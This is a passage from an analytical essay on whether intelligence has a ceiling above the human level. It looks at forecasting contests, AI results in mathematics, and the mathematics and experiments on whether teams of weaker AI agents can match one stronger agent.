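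Deutsch claims there is an entry threshold above which a mind can reach any explanation, and below which no amount of effort would let it explain why the stars shine. If he is right, an AI could never have ideas that are as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a dog. But minds above the threshold could still differ greatly in what they can do in practice. A computer from 1975 and one from 2026 are both universal, yet the newer one is far more useful. Someone who can understand a proof also may not be able to find it within a lifetime.

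Reliability may matter as much as speed or memory. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single undetected mistake spoils the result. A reasoner who gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of finishing without a mistake. At 99.9% the chance is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. All three reasoners could understand every step. Checking helps the weaker ones, but it takes time and is also prone to error. So Deutsch's view is compatible with very large returns to ability above the human level.

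### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) considers what happens when a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, for example by designing faster computers or better algorithms. Yudkowsky calls the gain from doing so the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If each improvement allows another half as large, the improvements shrink toward nothing and add up to only twice the first. If each allows one slightly larger than itself, the improvements keep growing until something else stops them, and a ceiling far above the human level wouldn't prevent that growth.

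Yudkowsky's evidence includes the human brain, which roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour a bigger brain only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Yudkowsky takes the growth as a sign that this benefit was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving and could make better use of more tissue. On this reading, returns kept increasing up to the human level, and it would be a coincidence if they stopped increasing exactly there.

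Others use the same history to argue for a ceiling. Human brains stopped growing long ago, which might mean that more intelligence had stopped being useful. But it might equally mean that the drawbacks had become too great, since the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neither constraint applies to a data centre. The history is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because a bigger brain may have been useful mainly for outwitting other people, and that would be weak evidence about returns in science. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as explicit curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

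Smith takes the ceiling seriously but also gives reasons to expect large gains from AI. In the full version of the essay, which Asia Times republished, Smith proposes that some regularities are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but are not chaotic, and calls them "cloud laws". For example, linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation and made little progress, and then language models learned to converse anyway. Smith suggests that economics, turbulence or the behaviour of plasma may have cloud laws too.

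If so, Chollet's claim about tools fails in those fields, because scientists can pool only what each of them can put into words. Smith makes a related point about manufacturing. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks that different employees know. An AI that could watch everyone at once might learn the tricks and improve on them without being any cleverer than the employees. Cloud laws are still mostly a conjecture outside language. Language shows that AI can match people at something nobody understands, which isn't quite the same as surpassing them.

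### The record in forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is unusually easy to check, because forecasters have competed in public for years and their forecasts can be compared with what happened. When the prediction was made, people were clearly ahead of AI. The website Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost by 20.03 points per question. They lost by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

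The points come from comparing the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcomes that occurred. A deficit of 20 means that the bots' probabilities were about 18% lower than the professionals' on average, and a deficit of 0.26 means they were about a quarter of one per cent lower. The summer gap is also far too small to show which team was better, because Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points in either direction.

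AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, where hundreds of entrants compete individually. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. On ForecastBench, another long-running comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

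Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to that extrapolation. The firm, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says AI hasn't matched them in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Winning a cup is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the winner among hundreds of entrants usually needs some luck. In Wilson's individual ranking for the summer, four professionals finished above every bot.

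Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far on the comparison closest to the one they described, a team of trained people against AI. This doesn't show that their reason for it is correct. If both teams are near the limit of what anyone could predict, they should tie this year and every year after, but a steadily improving bot team would also tie with the professionals as it passed them. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, and a tie in summer 2026 fits that well. The change from spring to summer doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it has a margin of error of about seven points.

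Some evidence suggests that neither team has reached a ceiling. Wilson notes that the average gap is small compared with the variation between questions. Two teams at the ceiling with the same information would give the same probabilities and score about zero against each other on every question. These teams often disagreed, so on many questions at least one either made a reducible error or missed something the other knew. Averaging the two teams' forecasts would be a useful test, because if the average reliably beat both teams, there would have to be room for improvement.

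The people who build forecasting bots also see obvious things to fix. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, mentions that bots are sometimes too confident and can't open some web pages that people can read. They can already do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which got it past a limit on information without any improvement in its reasoning.

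Within the human range, more skilled forecasters have certainly done better. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be surprising if market prices already reflected everything anyone could know. However, in a market with many traders, a few will make very large gains by chance, and reporters tend to write about those traders.

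Bots and professional forecasters could also tie for a reason unrelated to the limits of prediction. Bots learn from human writing and read human forecasts, including market prices, so they may drift towards the human consensus. Good Judgment similarly complains that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. The professionals also increasingly use AI for research, which makes the two teams more alike. If bots pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons, the ceiling wasn't where Narayanan and Kapoor put it, but their explanation will look a good deal stronger if much better models keep tying with people.

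### The record in mathematics

The results in mathematics don't have this ambiguity. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. According to the conjecture, if a map built from polynomials passes a certain local test everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. OpenAI mentions in its article on ARC-AGI-3 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks from the 1970s. A large team of agents later produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

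Able people had worked on these problems for decades, with computers and with each other's help, which is the combination that Chollet thinks comes close to the limit. The proofs show that human performance had not reached the limit in mathematics, and that more ability, or more speed, still helped a lot beyond the point that the best mathematicians had reached. People might have found the proofs themselves given another century, and Deutsch would expect them to be able to follow the proofs now.

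The change was recent and quick. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI had solved six of the ten previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof, but still fell short of top mathematicians. Famous solved problems make AI look more capable than it is, because failed attempts at other conjectures usually go unreported. But even those successes would be impossible if intelligence had a ceiling at the human level.

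Differences between mathematics and forecasting explain much of the contrast. The axioms and definitions already determine whether a proof is correct, so there is no irreducible error, as there is in predicting an election, and a mathematician doesn't have to wait for new data. A laboratory can also use a verifier to train a model on millions of problems. A forecaster gets one outcome per question, often months later, and even a perfect forecast of 70% looks wrong three times in ten.

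Whether intelligence has a ceiling therefore depends on the task. Short-range political forecasting may have a ceiling not far above the best human forecasters, while mathematics shows no sign of one yet. Tasks within a single field can differ too. In medicine, chance and missing data may dominate in predicting how one patient will respond to a drug, but they probably matter less in designing the drug.

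### Verifiable and open-ended work

A good deal of valuable work has no verifier, and AI's record there is much weaker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor et al. still expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on further gains in capability.

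Human researchers write papers that reviewers accept, so the chasm can't be a ceiling set by irreducible error. Agents may lack some ability that good researchers have, such as judging which question is worth a year's work, or laboratories may find it harder to train a skill that they can't score automatically. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve. If newer models start to produce acceptable papers although no one has found a way to score research automatically, then the earlier ones lacked general ability.

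## Mathematical models of many weak agents against one strong agent

AI agents do best on work that is easy to check. Checking also matters a great deal when a laboratory tries to make up for weak agents by running more of them. The short calculations in this section show why, for teams that vote, average their estimates, search until one agent succeeds, check each step of a long task, or divide up the work. Real teams only partly meet the assumptions, but the calculations show what a laboratory would need to know about a team before relying on more agents.

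### Majority voting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a large jury is more reliable than a small one. Suppose that each voter picks one of two answers, is right with probability p, and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority of 11 voters is right when at least 6 of them are, which happens about 75% of the time if p is 0.6. With 101 voters, this rises to about 98%. If p is 0.4, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and the majority of 101 only 2%.

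A large vote works because chance errors tend to cancel out. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so it must fall about two standard deviations below average for the majority to be wrong. This spread shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, so a team whose members have half the margin over 50% must be four times as large to be equally accurate. About 100 voters at 60%, 400 at 55% or 10,000 at 51% will all reach roughly 98%. Voting can replace ability in this setting, but it takes a very large number of voters when each is barely better than chance.

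When there are more than two possible answers, a team can vote for the right one even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer gets more votes than any single wrong answer. Suppose each agent is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 7% of the votes, so the right one wins easily in a large team. But if 40% of the votes go to one tempting wrong answer, the team picks that answer instead.

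A benchmark score can hide this because it is an average over questions. An agent that scores 60% might be right 82% of the time on half of the questions and 38% on the other half. If these are yes-or-no questions, a very large team will get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. It will score about 50%, which is worse than a single agent.

### Correlated mistakes

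In that example, the agents make independent mistakes on any particular question, but they all find the same questions hard, so their mistakes are correlated across the whole benchmark. Copies of one model are likely to have this problem, and a simple formula shows how serious it can be.

Suppose n agents each estimate how long a project will take, and the team uses the average. Their estimates are right on average, but each has an error with variance v, which is the average squared error. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance v/n. Now suppose that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is then nv, from the individual errors, plus n(n − 1)ρv, from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

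v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A team of m independent agents would have variance v/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the n correlated agents shows that they are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. Adding more agents never raises this number above five, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows.

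In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) derive the same limit for a team that reports to one central agent. The team's squared error can't fall below ρ times that of a single member, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors. So if ρ is 0.2, one strong agent with a tenth of a weak agent's squared error will beat any number of the weak ones. Lowering ρ to 0.05 would raise the maximum reduction in squared error from fivefold to twentyfold. Mixing different models, as Singer and Garzino Demo advise, could therefore help far more than adding another thousand copies of the same one.

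For votes, the cap is only a rough guide. In the benchmark with hard and easy halves, the average accuracy is 60%, the correlation is about 0.2, and a very large team scores 50%. Liu and colleagues use a different model of shared mistakes, in which all the agents cast the same vote with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently. With the same accuracy and correlation, a very large team in this model is right 60% of the time when the agents all cast the same vote and almost always when they vote independently, or 92% of the time overall. Predicting how well a vote will do requires knowing how often most of the agents are wrong at once, which can't be worked out from the average correlation alone.

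### Searching with a verifier

A team with a verifier needs only one of its agents to be right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% for a thousand attempts and 95% for three thousand. If the team instead put the thousand attempts to a vote, the one or two correct answers would lose once a few wrong attempts gave the same answer.

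When p, the chance of success on each attempt, is small, the overall chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by k, the number of attempts. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt therefore needs a tenth as many attempts to reach the same overall chance, and it is cheaper to use if each attempt costs less than ten times as much.

The exchange fails when p = 0, which is the strict form of the entry threshold. In practice the threshold is less sharp, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text. But a probability of one in 10^50 is no more useful to a laboratory than zero. Repeated failure also cannot prove that p is zero, since p could still plausibly be as high as 0.003 after a thousand failures in a row. For practical purposes, a task is therefore below the threshold if p is much less than one divided by the number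 of attempts the laboratory can make.

Checking partial progress can move a task across this threshold. Suppose a proof needs 20 ideas, and a model has a one-in-ten chance of producing each one. If a verifier can check only the finished proof, the model will need about 10^20 attempts. If the verifier can confirm each idea separately, the model needs an average of ten attempts per idea, or 200 in total. The proof checker Lean does only part of this, because it can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it leads toward the theorem. A team of agents can therefore prove many true statements without getting closer to proving the theorem.

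To be useful in a hard search, the verifier also has to accept wrong answers much less often than the model finds right ones. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.001 and the verifier accepts 1% of incorrect answers. A thousand attempts will produce about one correct answer and ten incorrect ones that pass the check, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. More attempts don't improve this figure, because they add correct and incorrect answers in the same proportion. Proof checkers are reliable enough, but a person skimming a plausible research paper may not be.

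### Committees as boosting

In machine learning, *boosting* combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Robert Schapire's 1990 theorem, *Strength of weak learnability*, shows that if a learning method can always do slightly better than guessing, an algorithm can use it to reach any accuracy short of perfection. The algorithm trains one predictor after another, focusing each on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. According to *Isomorphic Functionalities between Ant Colony and Ensemble Learning* (2026), the number of rounds grows with one over the square of the predictor's edge over guessing. If the edge is half as large, boosting needs about four times as many rounds, as with Condorcet's voters.

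The theorem doesn't guarantee that enough weak agents can solve every problem, because it assumes that the method beats guessing even on a set made up entirely of the hardest examples, so there can't be a group of examples on which every predictor is useless. Boosting also needs the right answers to its training examples, which a team working on a new problem doesn't have.

*Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to committees of language models. Some calls to a model propose the next move, others act as critics and reject bad proposals, and others compare the remaining proposals in pairs. The committee must meet two separate requirements, *coverage* (a good move appears among the proposals) and *identifiability* (the committee can recognise that move).

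A model that usually proposes good moves can provably fail to identify the bad ones. Suppose a model chooses equally often among ten possible moves, nine good and one bad. Its proposals look the same whichever move is bad, so even a million of them can't be used to work out which one to avoid. A committee of such models needs another source of information, such as running the code or checking the proof.

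A model that already knows something about the subject can provide part of that information as a critic, but the committee may need many critics. Suppose there are eight proposals, each critic catches a bad move half the time, and each comparison favours a good move over a bad one 80% of the time. With five critics per proposal and five comparisons per pair, Sunkaraneni and colleagues' formula guarantees only that a bad move beats the available good ones at most 81% of the time. With ten critics and twenty comparisons, the limit drops below 0.2%. This assumes that the critics make independent mistakes, but copies of one model may all accept the same bad argument.

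Even perfect critics can't choose a move that no agent proposes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the tasks on which a model has no chance its *blind spots*. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on four-fifths of the tasks and no chance on the rest, so it solves 40% of them on the first attempt. With this average, the search formula gives a success rate of 98% after eight attempts. The actual rate is just under 80%, and more attempts can't raise it above 80%.

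They tested the committee on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which hidden tests decide whether a fix works. One attempt by a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of the problems. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected if the attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard. Sixteen attempts solved one more problem than eight.

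The committee chose among eight attempts without seeing the hidden tests and scored 76.4%, the same as two much stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, working alone. Galanti (2026) notes in *Agentic Systems as Boosting* that this recovers about 78% of the possible gain from having eight attempts. Critics alone reached 72.0%. The comparisons were more useful, partly because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the verdict stayed the same.

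This is good evidence that a weak model can find more solutions than its standalone score reflects. The budgets weren't equal, though, because each problem took eight proposals, up to 40 critic votes and a tournament of comparisons. The paper's chart also gives a standalone score of 69.8% for the small model, which would make the gain somewhat smaller. In the same chart, GPT-5.5 alone solves 82.6% of the problems, more than the 79.0% that a perfect judge could have reached with the small model's eight attempts. At this point, better judgement can't make up for the difference in ability.

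### Voting on every step

Small error rates compound over long tasks, so a reasoner with 99% accuracy per step almost never gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake. Having many agents vote on the final answer won't help much, because almost all of them will have made a mistake along the way. Having them vote on each step before going on to the next works much better.

One method is to keep asking agents for the next step until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is right with probability p. If every vote is swapped in a sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, the wrong answer wins by k votes. The swapped sequence has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. Every sequence can be paired this way, so the odds of accepting the wrong answer are also ((1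 − p)/p)^k. When these odds are small, they nearly equal the error rate.

With an accuracy per step of p = 0.99 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the error rate per step is about one in a million. Voting then raises the chance of finishing 1,000 steps from 0.004% to 99.9%, using slightly more than three votes per step on average. At this accuracy, each hundredfold increase in the number of steps requires a lead only about one vote larger. Less accurate agents need more votes. A 99% chance of finishing 1,000 steps takes a lead of 6 and about 7.5 votes per step at 90% accuracy, and a lead of 29 and about 145 votes per step at 60%, but no lead is large enough at 50%.

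Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models at the time could usually solve it with five or six disks but failed soon after. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to fresh agents running GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. The system made every move correctly.

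Each agent was given only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from agents whose reasoning had gone wrong. About 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding the long and misformatted answers also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which had been far higher than independent mistakes would produce. One unusually difficult step still took 18 rounds of voting.

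The experiment shows that voting can make a cheap model extremely reliable at carrying out a plan. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes per step of the models that Meyerson and colleagues measured, but they estimated that it would have cost more overall. They also calculated that reasoning models with still higher prices per token would have cost more even if they had made no mistakes. On this task, ability above a modest level was hardly worth paying for. But the agents didn't have to come up with the plan, because the researchers had divided the task into steps and put the strategy in every prompt. A short computer program can also solve the same puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues themselves distinguish between carrying out a plan and coming up with one, and they describe their first attempts to have agents divide up a task, on multiplying large numbers, as preliminary.

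The steps also have to be short. If each agent carried out 1,000 moves between votes at 99% accuracy per move, almost every answer would contain a mistake, leaving few correct ones to count. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the task would cost roughly 20,000 times as much as it would with a vote on every move. Votes are also easy to count when the answer is "move disk 3 to peg 2", because two agents with the same answer write the same thing. But two good paragraphs of a legal argument hardly ever match, so another model would have to judge whether they make the same point.

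### More agents or a stronger one

These calculations mostly show whether adding agents improves a team. A laboratory with a fixed budget also needs to know whether giving all the compute to one agent would work better. Liu and colleagues' model addresses this for teams that answer yes-or-no questions.

An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a very large team can't send everything to one member. Liu and colleagues instead arrange the team as a tree. In a tree with groups of five, each agent in the second layer takes a majority vote of five agents in the first, and each later layer does the same with the layer below it, up to a single agent at the top. If there were no reading limit, one agent that saw every message could do at least as well, since summaries can lose information but can't add any.

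They measure ability by an agent's advantage over guessing, which is twice its accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 50% gives an advantage of 0, 55% gives 0.1, and 100% gives 1. For agents only slightly better than chance, a majority of five independent votes multiplies the advantage by 1.875. Correlated mistakes and misread messages reduce this gain. Liu and colleagues write γ for the share of the advantage that survives each message, so γ is 0.8 if the reader gets one vote in ten backwards and 0.5 if it gets one in four backwards. For groups of five, each layer then multiplies a small advantage by

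α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1.875)

If α is above 1, the advantage grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If α is 1 or less, the advantage shrinks toward zero. This change in behavior at α = 1 is the phase transition in the paper's title, by analogy with water freezing when its temperature falls slightly below its freezing point.

The value of γ can make a large difference. Suppose agents are right 55% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, and are arranged in a tree ten layers deep with nearly ten million at the bottom. If γ is 0.8, α is 1.36 and the agent at the top is right about 94% of the time. If γ is 0.5, α is 0.85 and the top agent is right at most 51% of the time, which is worse than a single agent answering alone.

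An α above 1 means only that a tree beats one of its own members. To find out whether it also beats a single agent given the whole budget, Liu and colleagues compare two exponents. They assume that a single agent's advantage grows as its compute raised to the power β, and that a tree's advantage grows as the number of agents raised to the power s, where s is log α divided by log 5 for groups of five. With a large budget, adding agents is better if s is greater than β, and giving one agent more compute is better if s is smaller.

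With α at 1.36, s is about 0.19, so doubling the number of agents raises the advantage by about 14%. If β is 0.1, doubling one agent's compute raises its advantage by only 7%, and the tree does better once the budget is large enough to cover the tokens used for communication. The best tree in this example would spend nearly half of its tokens on messages. If β is 0.3, doubling one agent's compute raises its advantage by 23%, and the single agent does better. Liu and colleagues also prove that s can never exceed 0.5 in a tree of majority votes, for the same reason that Condorcet's jury needs four times as many voters to make up for halving each voter's margin. Such a tree therefore falls behind an agent whose advantage grows faster than the square root of its compute.

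These comparisons hold only while the advantages are small. With γ at 0.8 and a correlation of 0.2, even an infinitely deep tree would be right only about 96% of the time, because the agents in each layer misread some of the votes from the layer below. All the agents in the tree also work on the same question, while much of the appeal of a real team is that its members can do different things.

Liu and colleagues checked the theory only with simulations that follow its own assumptions, so the close match to the predicted boundary mostly confirms the algebra. They present the theory as a way to diagnose what limits a team. That seems about right, since it is hard to see how a few numbers could predict how well a real team will do. The theory compares agents that run the same AI model with different amounts of compute, so β doesn't capture the possibility that a newly trained model can solve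 problems the old one can't solve with any amount of compute.

### Dividing up the work

Often a team divides a task so that it can finish sooner. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits how much time this can save. Suppose one agent would take one unit of time, and a share f of the work can run in parallel. The rest has to happen in order, perhaps because each step depends on the result of the one before. With n agents, the parallel part takes f/n and the rest still takes 1 − f. The team is therefore faster than one agent by a factor of

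1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel, ten agents finish 5.3 times faster than one, a hundred finish 9.2 times faster, and ten thousand finish 9.99 times faster. The speedup can never exceed tenfold, because adding agents doesn't shorten the sequential tenth of the work. For 10,000 agents to give even a 5,000-fold speedup, no more than about one part in 10,000 of the work can be sequential.

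The Towers of Hanoi run is an extreme case. Agents could vote on a move at the same time, but they had to settle each move before starting the next. Adding agents made the result more reliable but barely reduced the time needed for the million steps, whereas agents that worked twice as fast would have halved it.

Coordination can reduce the speedup further. If each additional agent adds one ten-thousandth of the original time in messages and meetings, the best team for the 90% parallel task has about 95 agents and finishes 8.4 times faster than one agent. A team of 1,000 is only five times faster, and a team of 10,000 is slower than a single agent. The coordination time per agent is an invented figure, and measured speedups are a better guide to real teams.

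Amdahl's law also shows why it is risky to extrapolate from small teams. Economists often assume that output grows as the number of workers raised to a fixed power λ. On the 90% parallel task, the speedup from one agent to ten corresponds to a λ of 0.72, but λ falls to 0.24 from ten to a hundred and to 0.03 from a hundred to a thousand. A forecaster who measured only the first step and held λ fixed would expect a thousand agents to work about 145 times faster than one, while Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 9.9.

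However, a laboratory with more agents may choose a larger task. Suppose a project takes one agent an hour of planning and nine hours of checking cases. A hundred agents can't finish it in less than an hour. But if there are always more cases worth checking, they can plan for an hour and then do 900 hours of checking in the next nine hours, which is about 90 times as much work as one agent could do in the same time. Amdahl's limit is therefore less severe for someone with a long list of useful things to try than for someone who needs one particular result quickly.

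Dividing the work saves time, but it doesn't make any part easier. If no agent on the team can do one part, the project will still fail. The table shows when extra agents can make up for lower ability under each arrangement.

| How the team uses its agents | Numbers can replace ability if | Extra agents stop helping when |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on an answer | The right answer is the most common one on each question | The remaining questions are ones that most of the agents get wrong together |
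| Averaging estimates | The agents' errors have a low correlation, ρ | The team is worth about 1/ρ independent agents |
| Searching with a verifier | Each attempt has a realistic chance, and the verifier accepts wrong answers much less often than the agents find right ones | Only blind spots are left |
| Proposing, criticising and comparing | Good proposals appear, and the critics have some way to recognise them | No agent proposes a good answer, or the critics share the proposers' mistakes |
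| Voting on every step | Somebody can divide the task into short steps, and the right answer is the most common one at each | One step is too hard, or nobody knows what the steps are |
| A tree of majority votes | α is above 1, and s is greater than β | Misread messages and shared mistakes cancel the gain from another layer |
| Dividing up the work | Each part is within a single agent's ability, and few parts have to wait for others | The sequential part or the cost of coordination takes up most of the time |

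## Experiments that give a team and a single agent the same budget

The calculations show what a team's success depends on, but not how well real agents divide work, check each other or share what they find. Experiments can show this if the single agent gets as much compute as the team. Several of the best-known early results came from giving the team far more compute.

### Early results and extra compute

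In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked a model the same question many times and took the most common answer. With this method, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) performed about as well as one with 70 billion. But the small model gave many answers to each question, while the large model gave only one. Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the small model can give only about five answers with the compute the large model needs for one. A fair test would limit the small model to about five answers, or take the most common of many answers from the large model too.

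In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported a much larger gain. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

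Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the agent. On BrowseComp, a different test in which agents look for obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Extra tokens therefore probably account for much of the 90.2%. But a team can sometimes make good use of tokens that one agent would waste. Even with four times the tokens, a single agent might not have done as well, because it could have filled up its context (the text it can read at once) long before it reached the last company.

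### Where teams gained and lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried to vary only the model and the way the agents worked together, keeping the prompts, tools and nominal compute budgets the same across 260 configurations.

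Most of the teams had three agents. In an *independent* team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. A *centralised* team also had an *orchestrator*, an agent that hands out the work and combines the results. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debated for three rounds. A *hybrid* team had an orchestrator, but the other agents could also talk to each other. The table shows average success rates from the revised preprint of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

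| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's research questions) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | about 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across many web pages) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | about 21%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and scheduling) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | about 56%, independent |
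| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Across all six benchmarks, single agents averaged 46.6% and decentralised teams 47.7%, so even the best kind of team made little difference overall. Independent teams averaged 37.0%. Their final step didn't compare the answers or take a vote, so this result provides little evidence about majority voting.

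At one extreme, a question about a merger might require regulatory news, company filings and an assessment of how the businesses would operate together. Three agents can look into these at the same time, and the orchestrator can then combine their findings. At the other extreme, a single agent in PlanCraft can make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the blocks in place and craft the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a useful job. The team used much of its budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

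More capable models did better under every arrangement. Kim and colleagues found no sign that this benefit levelled off between the weakest model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the strongest, GPT-5. The trend is only borderline significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks (six). Still, in these experiments, using a more capable model improved results more than adding agents did.

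### The 45% threshold

A single agent's score was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues report in the preprint that adding agents is unlikely to improve the result once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. This threshold concerns the returns to adding agents, so it doesn't show whether greater ability keeps improving results. They describe it as a practical rule for choosing a design and don't claim it is universal.

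The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark used to check it, which covered SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the problems alone and between 25% and 35% in the four kinds of team. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and between 30% and 55% in teams.

The evidence that teams don't help strong agents is better than the evidence that they help weak ones. The count of 15 is correct if a team "helps" whenever the best of the four designs beats the single agent. But if all five arrangements were equally good, the best of the four teams would beat the single agent about 80% of the time by luck. At least one team beat the single agent in each of the nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, which would happen by luck about 13% of the time. In the other seven, the single agent beat all four teams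 six times, which is much harder to explain by luck. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so any of them could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

The exact position of the threshold is also doubtful. Kim and colleagues calculate it by dividing one estimated effect by another. The first, the effect of adding agents when the single agent's score is average, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second is how much less the extra agents help as that score rises. Its p-value is 0.004 if all 260 configurations are treated as independent, but 0.105, which is not usually considered significant, when the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being alike.

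Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of the single agent's score from the effects of other differences between tasks. The single agent scores above 45% on PlanCraft, but the task's steps also have to happen in order, and either could explain why teams fail at it. Teams can also help when the single agent scores above the threshold. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on Finance Agent, just above it, and 79% with an orchestrator, according to the preprint.

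The first version of the preprint, from December 2025, made stronger claims. It covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and its statistical model explained 51% of the variation in results that the researchers had held back to test it. With six benchmarks, the published figure is 37%, or 41% with a measure of ability based on the tasks themselves. The first version also reported, as a main finding, that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, but in the larger data set that effect is no longer significant after allowing for similarity among results from the same benchmark. Both versions report that the statistical model correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tried it on three newer AI models, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, and a simpler team always did better.

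### Equal thinking

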